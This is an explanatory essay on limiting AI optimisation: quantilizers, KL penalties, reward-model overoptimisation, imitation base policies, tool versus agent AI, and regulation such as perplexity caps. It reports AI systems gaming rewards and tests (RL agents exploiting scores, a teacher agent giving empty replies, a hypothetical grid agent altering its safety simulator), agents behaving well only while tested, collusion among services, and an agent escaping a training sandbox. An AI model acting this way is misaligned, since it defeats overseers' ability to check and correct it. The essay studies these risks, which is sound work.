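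Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its score measured how far it leaned. RL agents exploited the score in all three tasks and achieved less of what the designer wanted than the quantilizers did. Only the strictest quantilizer on the hopping task (q = 1%) did substantially better than an imitator, and on the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task covered by the theoretical guarantee.

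Developers can get a similar effect with best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from a language model and uses the one with the highest score. This makes any answer at most N times as likely as it would be in a single draw. A comment under *Explained simply quantilizers* describes the method as almost as good as a quantilizer and simpler to build.

### What a KL penalty allows

Developers of language models usually rely on a KL penalty instead. If β(a) is the base policy's probability for action a and π(a) is the trained system's, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is

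KL(π‖β) = sum of π(a) × log₂[π(a)/β(a)],

measured in bits. Training increases the average reward minus a multiple of this number. Some developers adjust the multiple to keep the divergence near a target, which then works like a budget.

An action that the base policy would never take has infinite cost, so it stays impossible. Rare actions are much cheaper. For an event that the base policy makes happen one time in a million, the costs are:

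| Probability after training | KL cost in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 0.12 |
| 10% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 9.0 |
| 100% | 19.9 |

Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million under the base policy. A 1% quantilizer can raise that probability to at most one in ten thousand, and its KL divergence from the base policy is at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Another policy with a divergence of 6.6 bits could raise the probability to 38 per cent. A KL limit restricts the average departure from the base policy, while a quantilizer also limits how much more likely each action can become.

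Making the event certain takes about 20 bits. Over an interaction of 2,000 tokens, that averages 0.01 bits per token, so even a small per-token budget can allow the event in a long interaction. A penalty without a fixed budget has a similar weakness. If the penalty is 0.1 points per bit, the event becomes worthwhile once it scores about 2 points more than ordinary behaviour.

The damage this does depends on how large the errors in the reward can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors with "heavy tails", where enormous errors are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose an error worth a million points occurs in one answer in a billion. Raising its frequency to one in 100,000 adds 10 points to the average reward but only about 0.0001 bits to the divergence. Nearly all the answers stay the same, so the system is no more useful. Kwa and colleagues prove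 that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

They also prove that if the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, loosening the penalty can make the system as useful as one likes. They sampled scores from two open reward models, which are networks trained to predict human ratings, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text that one of the models would score too highly. Using the best string 1 per cent of the time would raise the KL divergence by 19 bits and the average score by only about 0.02 points. However, they think that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality, and that future rewards could have heavier tails. A reward with an upper limit would rule out the extreme case.

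### When the base policy is only an imitation

A language model's base policy is a prediction of what people would do. Cohen and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to this prediction and still do things people would not do.

Suppose the researcher would never forge a result, but the imitator, an excellent copy of her, has slight uncertainty about this and gives forgery a probability of one in a million. An RL agent can then forge results every time with a KL divergence of 20 bits from the imitator, although its divergence from the researcher is infinite.

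More training data would normally make the imitator surer that she does not forge results. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about situations that the data does not cover. It concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every computer program and favours short ones. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the researcher well.
2. Add an instruction that, once some new event has happened, the program should switch to seeking reward. Suppose this makes it Δ bits longer.
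3. The altered program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
4. Until the event happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes this ratio.
5. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives reward-seeking behaviour a share of at least 2^(−Δ). An RL agent can make that behaviour certain for about Δ bits.

Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes x. Then

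Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d,

where U is the reward, E is the event, and d is a small constant for the code that searches for good plans. The remaining term describes a number that the search needs, which is the target value v multiplied by the probability ξ that the imitator gave to everything so far.

A program that adds up the rewards is very short, and a new event can be simple too, such as the agency's first trial in another country. If Δ were 200 bits, a system that wrote 200,000 tokens could make the switch for an average of 0.001 bits per token. Δ is the same however careful the researchers in the records were, and it applies only once.

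A longer record leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but this helps very little. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the record lengthens, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

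### A teacher who says nothing

No real system is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a language model. They used Mixtral-8x7B to write conversations between a teacher and a student. An RL agent wrote the teacher's lines, and the unmodified model wrote the student's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive another program judged the reply to be. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

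The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (14 or 29 bits) for the whole conversation. They built the network so that it could not exceed the budget, which is stricter than usual industry practice.

The agents learned to give empty replies. When the teacher's reply is empty, the student's usually is too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns 0.5 points. Empty replies also leave room for more replies. Starting this pattern used much of the KL budget, but continuing it used almost none, because a model assigns a high probability to another empty line after several in a row. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more rewards.

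When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations, it preferred the original model's teacher to the 10-nat agent 85 per cent of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time. In longer conversations, empty lines were about as frequent as in shorter ones with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the same total budget had to cover more tokens. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

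They also considered whether real teachers might behave this way. A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the model of people would do in only about one conversation in 22,000. They doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent's behaviour was probably further from that of real people than from that of the model.

The experiment tests only part of the theory, and the rude teacher it produced is not a catastrophe. The theorem's reward-seeking program is simple because it earns the most reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment still supports the claim that RL can find a simple, inhuman pattern that an imitator has not ruled out, and then keep to it with only a small KL penalty.

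### A stricter base policy

Cohen and colleagues propose using the imitator that asks for help when uncertain as the base policy. In the earlier example of test animals with a fever, an ordinary imitator went straight to human volunteers with probability 0.06, although the researcher never would. An RL agent could raise that probability to 1 with a KL divergence of about 4 bits from this imitator. The cautious imitator gives the same action a probability of 0, so no finite KL limit would allow the agent to take it.

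When its guarantee holds, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the researcher would. Calculating KL divergence involves dividing by these probabilities, so smaller ones make the divergence larger. A KL limit measured from the imitator is therefore at least as strict as one measured from the researcher. But nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of this imitator.

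In an online discussion of the paper, one critic objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. A defender answered that if designers can extend past rewards to a new situation, they can probably extend normal behaviour to it as well. The critic replied that rewards extend further, because people can recognise that an AI has won a game of chess or cured malaria even if it took steps they would never have taken.

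This is a fair point about usefulness, and Cohen and colleagues accept that their method could limit what a superhuman system achieves. It is less persuasive about safety, because people can recognise a cure for malaria but may miss other effects of the unfamiliar plan that produced it.

### Measuring too much optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far ordinary language models can move from a base policy before they get worse. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained proxy reward models on its ratings, and optimised language models against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose and then fell.

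For RL, the change in the gold score fits the formula

R = d × (α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence in nats, and α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, chosen here for illustration, the curve looks like this:

| KL divergence (nats) | Change in true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 |
| 5 | +1.5 |
| 20 | +1.8 |
| 50 | +1.5 |
| 148 | 0 |
| 200 | −0.8 |

Under this formula, the whole gain has always disappeared by the time the divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

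In these experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. The penalty could therefore help only by keeping a system from diverging too far.

Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula to methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier finding that when a quarter of the preference labels are wrong, choosing the best of more than 16 answers makes results worse.

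The peak can also be hard to predict from the divergence alone. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely at a divergence similar to one that models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters reached without immediate collapse. These models were trained without the usual KL constraint, and training with it stayed stable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes lowering the reward for answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are least reliable.

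The most recent measurements link the safe distance to the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

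√(the smaller of log M and K).

The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. It suggests that developers should increase the budget only with the logarithm of the amount of feedback, because a larger budget adds no useful gain and risks over-optimisation. The highest possible gain also grows slowly with more feedback. In the theoretical model, if every comparison is relevant to the task, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about a quarter.

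### How much a designer would have to specify

In these experiments, too much optimisation produced worse text. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when too much optimisation would produce a catastrophe. They study what they call consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the system brought them about.

Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. An agent that does nothing leaves the grid unchanged, and one that acts at random will probably never get a change accepted. Suppose a very capable agent earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so it loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. This risks a catastrophic blackout. The designers could forbid that plan, but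 there are too many others to list.

Marklund and colleagues turn this into a theorem about information. In their simplest case, each possible outcome is safe with a small probability s and attainable with probability p, independently of every other outcome. The designer describes what people want before anyone knows which outcomes are attainable. A perfectly capable agent then finds the attainable outcome that scores highest. For the result to be safe with probability at least V, the description must contain at least

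(1/p) × [V log₂(V/s) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − s))]

bits of information about what people want. The expression in square brackets is the KL cost of raising an event's probability from s to V. If one outcome in a million is safe and V is only one half, it comes to 9 bits, as in the table of KL costs above.

The factor 1/p is there because the designer has to allow for the agent being unable to reach a given safe outcome. The objective therefore has to rank safe outcomes highly in about 1/p separate groups, and the designer can't infer anything about one group from information about another.

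| Chance that a given outcome is attainable | Information needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 18 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 bits |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 9 billion bits |

Each time a person compares two outcomes, they supply at most one bit. Nine billion bits would therefore take at least nine billion comparisons, which is 30,000 times as many as in Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset.

### Whether the assumptions fit

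The bound depends heavily on outcomes being independent. But real preferences follow patterns, and people can know that blackouts are bad without judging each possible blackout separately. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups, and all outcomes in a group are equally good. The bound then depends on the chance that the agent can reach some outcome in a given group.

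They argue that this chance may be no higher than for a single outcome, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That seems right for narrow groups, but a group as broad as "the power stays on and nobody is hurt" contains a vast number of different outcomes, and a capable agent could nearly always reach one of them. The theorem does not establish how detailed people's values are, so the bound could be as low as tens of bits if those values divide the world into a few broad groups, or enormous if they have many exceptions and details.

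It also assumes that the objective never changes. In practice, designers can watch a system at work and correct it, and the system can ask them about outcomes it is unsure of. Marklund and colleagues consider this approach promising but leave the analysis to future work. It would require a system that accepts correction, but Bostrom lists keeping one's present goals among the aims that most agents share.

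The theorem also assumes an agent that knows its environment and fully optimises its objective, whereas developers usually stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters. It does not cover objectives that score actions directly, as imitation does.

### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues' other main result is that a little optimisation can be better than none. Suppose an agent starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. Call this starting distribution P₀. The agent then moves to the distribution P that maximises

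λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P‖P₀),

where λ sets the strength of optimisation. They prove that however few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some λ above zero for which the agent does better on average than it did at the start. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The only condition is that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others.

The reason is easiest to see when λ is close to zero. The agent then shifts a little probability from policies with low proxy rewards to policies with high ones. If the proxy agrees with the designer's wishes even slightly more often than chance, this first shift helps. The guarantees for the vaccine quantilizer followed the same pattern, with the best result at 30% and a terrible one at 1%.

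However, the law guarantees only that a good setting exists, and the improvement could be tiny. The proof supplies a suitable proxy along with λ, but a real designer has to use whatever proxy is available. The proof also doesn't show how to find the right λ.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know in advance where more optimisation will stop helping. Drawing on other researchers' theorems, they explain that more optimisation keeps helping if extreme gaps between the proxy and the real goal are rarer than extremely good results, but becomes useless and then harmful if such gaps are more common. To know which case applies, designers would need a mathematical description of what they want, and they use a proxy because they lack one. Maier and colleagues therefore call for a limit on how strongly developers optimise general-purpose systems, either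 by stopping training early or by restricting model size.

They do not show where the limit should be. Aouad and colleagues' logarithmic rule partly answers this, but they could test it only because their gold model supplied the true reward. A health agency has no such model of everything it wants from a vaccine programme. It could gradually optimise more strongly and stop when results began to get worse. That may be good enough if going past the peak makes a report slightly worse, but not if it lets an outbreak grow.

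## Whether limited systems can compete with unlimited ones

Limiting one AI system does not stop others from building unlimited ones. Suppose a health agency limits its vaccine system, and a company sells an unlimited system that does the same work in a tenth of the time. Other agencies will want the company's system, and if it is dangerous, the cautious agency is in danger too. This objection applies to all four limits, because each makes a system less useful for some purposes and so gives someone a reason to build the system without it. Defenders of limits reply either that limited systems are good enough for nearly everything people want, or that laws and agreements could stop people from building unlimited ones.

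### The case that limited systems are enough

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example, reposted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he could, but it only scores them and shows him the best one. It has no goal that would be served by tricking him into taking that route.

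*Tools versus agents* compares his definitions. Both kinds of system first calculate which action would score highest. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. If someone asked for a way to prevent human suffering, the calculation might rank killing everyone above curing all diseases. A person reading the tool's summary could reject the plan to kill everyone.

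This works only if the person can see what is wrong with a plan. Stuart Armstrong noted that a summary might leave out an important drawback or present the plan in the most attractive light. A plan to let an outbreak grow around the trial sites could be summarised as "sites chosen for high case numbers".

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, extends the idea from one tool to an economy of "comprehensive AI services". People want AI to drive cars, prove theorems and care for patients, and a separate system could do each job. One service would develop new services, so the collection could keep growing without any single system that modifies itself and pursues its own goals. Drexler concludes that such agents offer "no compelling value". In biomedical research, for example, different systems could model cells, run experiments and compare proposals. The law already requires people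 to oversee much of this work, so he counts human oversight as part of the task.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part produces theories that could account for the data, and another answers questions by combining the theories' predictions, weighted by plausibility. Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for other systems. If a theory with weight 0.9 gives a proposed trial a 0.1 per cent chance of serious harm, and a theory with weight 0.1 gives it a 20 per cent chance, the combined estimate is about 2.1 per cent. A guardrail with a threshold of 1 per cent would therefore block the trial, even though the likelier theory's estimate is below the threshold. Bengio launched a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop such a system.

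The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a related proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that developers should build powerful tools that lack at least one of these.

| Proposal | What the system does | Limits it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Calculates and reports, while people act | Restricted tasks |
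| AI services | Does one kind of job with set time and resources | Restricted tasks, unambitious goals |
| Scientist AI | Explains data and estimates probabilities | Restricted tasks, and a form of myopia that ignores the effects of its answers |
| Aguirre's tools | Lacks autonomy, generality or high intelligence | Mainly a narrow domain |

None of these proposals depends on imitating people. Tool AI and Scientist AI also target the first premise of the argument for danger, that the system pursues outcomes in the world. The four limits mostly do not address this premise.

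### Why tools might lose to agents

Gwern Branwen replied to Karnofsky in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. His economic argument is that people slow a tool down. Suppose human review takes a share h of the time a project needs now, and AI does everything else s times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / [h + (1 − h)/s].

If a round of vaccine design takes ten days and review takes one of them, h is 0.1:

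| Speed-up of the other work (s) | Whole project, with review | Whole project, without review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 times | 11 times |
| 100 | 9.2 times | 111 times |
| 1,000 | 9.9 times | 1,111 times |

Review limits the project to a tenfold speedup, however good the AI becomes, so the incentive to drop review grows as AI improves.

Reviewers may also stop adding much. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

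Drexler accepts part of this argument and expects AI to take direct control where speed is critical, as in missile defence and financial trading. But he argues that people have time to make strategic decisions, and that a system able to make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options. A strategy that people choose slowly can still include fast responses, as nuclear strategy does. Vaccine work seems closer to Drexler's case than to Branwen's, because an immune response takes weeks to develop, so a day of review is rarely the main cause of delay.

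Branwen also argues that agents become more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to compute, which data to learn from, how to design their own networks and which experiments to run. Suppose a vaccine works only above some minimum dose, and there are 1,000 possible doses. If each test gives a clear answer, a system that chooses which doses to test can halve the remaining range each time and find the minimum in ten tests. A system that learns from randomly chosen doses would usually need hundreds of results to do as well. Similarly, AlphaGo began by predicting human moves, but it became superhuman by playing against itself.

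He also gives what he calls a trivial proof that an agent with enough experience should do at least as well as a tool, since it can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. The proof applies to whatever score the system learns from. But that score is usually a proxy for good work, and in the MONA experiments, agents with fewer ways to raise the proxy did better work.

Many of the choices on Branwen's list are also fairly harmless. Choosing the next dose to test, or the next example to train on, does not require a plan lasting years or any understanding of politicians. A designer could allow these choices and still keep the system's tasks narrow and its planning horizon short. The argument about learning is therefore a weaker argument against limited systems than the one about speed, which depends on what customers will pay for.

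### What developers have built

A narrow system such as AlphaFold can be very useful, but a general agent may be able to use it too. Branwen lists learning to use outside software as an advantage of agents. If one organisation relied on a narrow protein designer, a competitor could give the same program to an agent that also planned the experiments and ordered the materials. Drexler also expects specialised systems to work together, but he treats coordinating them as another service.

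Events so far support Branwen's view that developers would build agents. Karnofsky thought tools should be the default picture of advanced AI, and the first large language models did little except produce text. But within weeks of getting access to GPT-3 in June 2020, someone had connected it to a computer's command line and tried to make it act by itself. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that laboratories are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense. By late 2026, AI agents were doing some of the laboratories' own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says AI systems are increasingly building their own successors, and proposes tracking how much of this research AI performs and how well people oversee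 the agents.

It is less clear that being agents made these systems intelligent. Pachocki thinks most of their intelligence still comes from training a predictor. If he is right, developers who stopped building agents might keep much of the ability, but they would lose customers who want the work done for them.

### How limited systems could lead to an unlimited one

Even if every system in use were limited, one of them could help someone build an unlimited system. *Tools want to become agents* describes a simple way this might happen. Someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses the available resources. The tool is one of those resources and may be cleverer than anyone on the staff, so the best plan may be to let it run the project. This can be the tool's honest answer even if it has no goals of its own, and the person would have to reject the highest-scoring plan to keep the tool limited.

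*llms as a planning overhang* raises the concern that good planning tools would also make later agents more dangerous, because an agent could use them from the start. It considers whether researchers should therefore speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools, so that agents arrive while there is less for them to exploit. However, this would bring the danger from agents sooner, when laws might otherwise delay it.

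Drexler agrees that AI services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and thinks someone probably will build them unless others prevent it. But he argues that if very capable services come first, people can use them for advice and defence before any such agent exists, and can give the defenders far more resources than the agent has. This is reassuring only if people use that time to prepare.

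Drexler also suggests a way to get safer systems from an AI that developers do not trust:

1. They return to an earlier version that caused no concern, and repeat its development with variations.
2. They make the resulting systems compete to write the shortest program that can learn a wide range of tasks, such as translation and chemical synthesis.
3. They train that program separately for each job.

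Favouring short programs should exclude facts about history, geography and people, since the program can learn what it needs later. This resembles BoMAI's memory penalty, but it limits only what the program knows at the start. If the later training data covered politicians and computer networks, the program could still learn about them.

The other way to get around a limit is to combine many limited systems. One service proposes vaccine experiments, another predicts the results, a third emails suppliers, and a fourth checks what happened and prompts the first for the next proposal. Each service may plan only for its current task, while the whole loop pursues a two-year goal. If the agency keeps whichever loops get the best results, it may select for loops that gather money and influence. Population-based training similarly selected for cooperation in agents with a discount factor of 0.

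Drexler warns that connected services could develop such behaviour without anyone intending it, and calls for more research on how to avoid it. In the meantime, he proposes having independently built systems check one another's work. He thinks collusion among them would be fragile, because it requires many different systems to cooperate.

Bengio's guardrail would check actions whether they came from one agent or from a loop of services. It would have to be about as good at predicting harm as the system it checks is at causing it. Setting a risk threshold for each action separately also lets small risks add up over many actions, as they do over a quantilizer's many choices.

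### Limits by law or agreement

If unlimited systems keep an advantage, voluntary limits will not last long, and some researchers want governments to impose limits. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell focus on long-term planning agents, which prefer one plan to another when they expect it to serve a goal better over a long period.

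They argue that safety tests cannot show whether a very capable agent of this kind is safe. The agent might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. A test realistic enough to fool the agent might give it a real chance to do harm. They therefore propose that governments ban the building of such agents with dangerous capabilities. Regulators would decide which capabilities are dangerous, estimate the resources needed to produce them, and require developers to report relevant work. Imitators and agents with short horizons would remain legal, so the law would encourage developers to adopt two of the four limits.

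Such a law has to make cheating unprofitable. If a company expects to gain $1 billion from an illegal agent and has a 5 per cent chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $20 billion for cheating to lose money on average, or $2 billion if the chance is 50 per cent. Aguirre would add strict legal liability for the most dangerous combination of properties, along with caps on computing power.

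In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but a laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. This would restrict a system's overall ability but not its goals or planning horizon.

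They want shared rules because of the competition objection. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training sandbox, and said the pause had "a real competitive cost". Constantin also points out that the proposal does not give a first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or set a penalty. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

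### Measuring the limit

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, which falls as a model's predictions improve. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected that it doesn't measure anything a model learns from RL. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of o3, which has roughly the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 22 points higher on capability. A cap on loss would therefore limit the part of training that copies people and encourage laboratories to get more from RL, which rewards results. That would be a perverse outcome for anyone who wants limited systems.

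Perplexity is also easy to manipulate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that gives zero probability to any text containing the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its measured perplexity would be infinite, so no cap would apply to it. An auditor would spot this trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from legitimate changes in training.

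Larsen and colleagues raise two further problems with a perplexity cap. Today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build something stronger despite the cap. Laboratories could also keep discovering better training methods without using them, and progress could jump if the cap lapsed, a company broke it or someone stole the methods. The second problem also applies to a law against long-term planning agents, since a company could obey it while working out how to build one. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a perplexity cap with a reasonable outside judge, and would prefer one that also restricted research on better pretraining methods.

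### What an outsider could check

The four limits would require different inspections:

| Limit | What an inspector would examine | What the inspection might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Training data and code | Text that an RL-trained model wrote |
| Short planning horizon | Which rewards count at each step | A choice between finished systems based on long-term results |
| Narrow domain | Training data and tests of knowledge | Facts that the system gets later from search tools |
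| Unambitious goals | The reward formula and the system's choices in tests | Different behaviour when real power is available |

Imitation seems the easiest to verify, since an inspector only has to check whether training included reinforcement learning. A short horizon is nearly as easy to check in the code, but the inspector would also have to know how the company selected its models. Unambitious goals seem harder to verify, because the reward formula shows only what developers tried to produce, and no safe test can offer a system a real chance to take over the world.

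Inspecting the model also reveals little about how customers will use it. Karnofsky's tool and agent differ only in their last step, so a customer could turn the tool into an agent by adding a short program that carries out its recommendations. A regulator would have to watch what people do with these systems as well as how companies train them.

Competition makes limits harder to keep, and it also makes them harder to verify, because it gives companies a reason to withhold inspectors' findings. The evaluation group METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

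Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei's proposed principles for legislation include embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Evaluators with this access could read the training data and the reward code, which would cover most of what they need to check for imitation, short planning horizons and narrow domains, but they would still have no direct way to read a trained system's goals.
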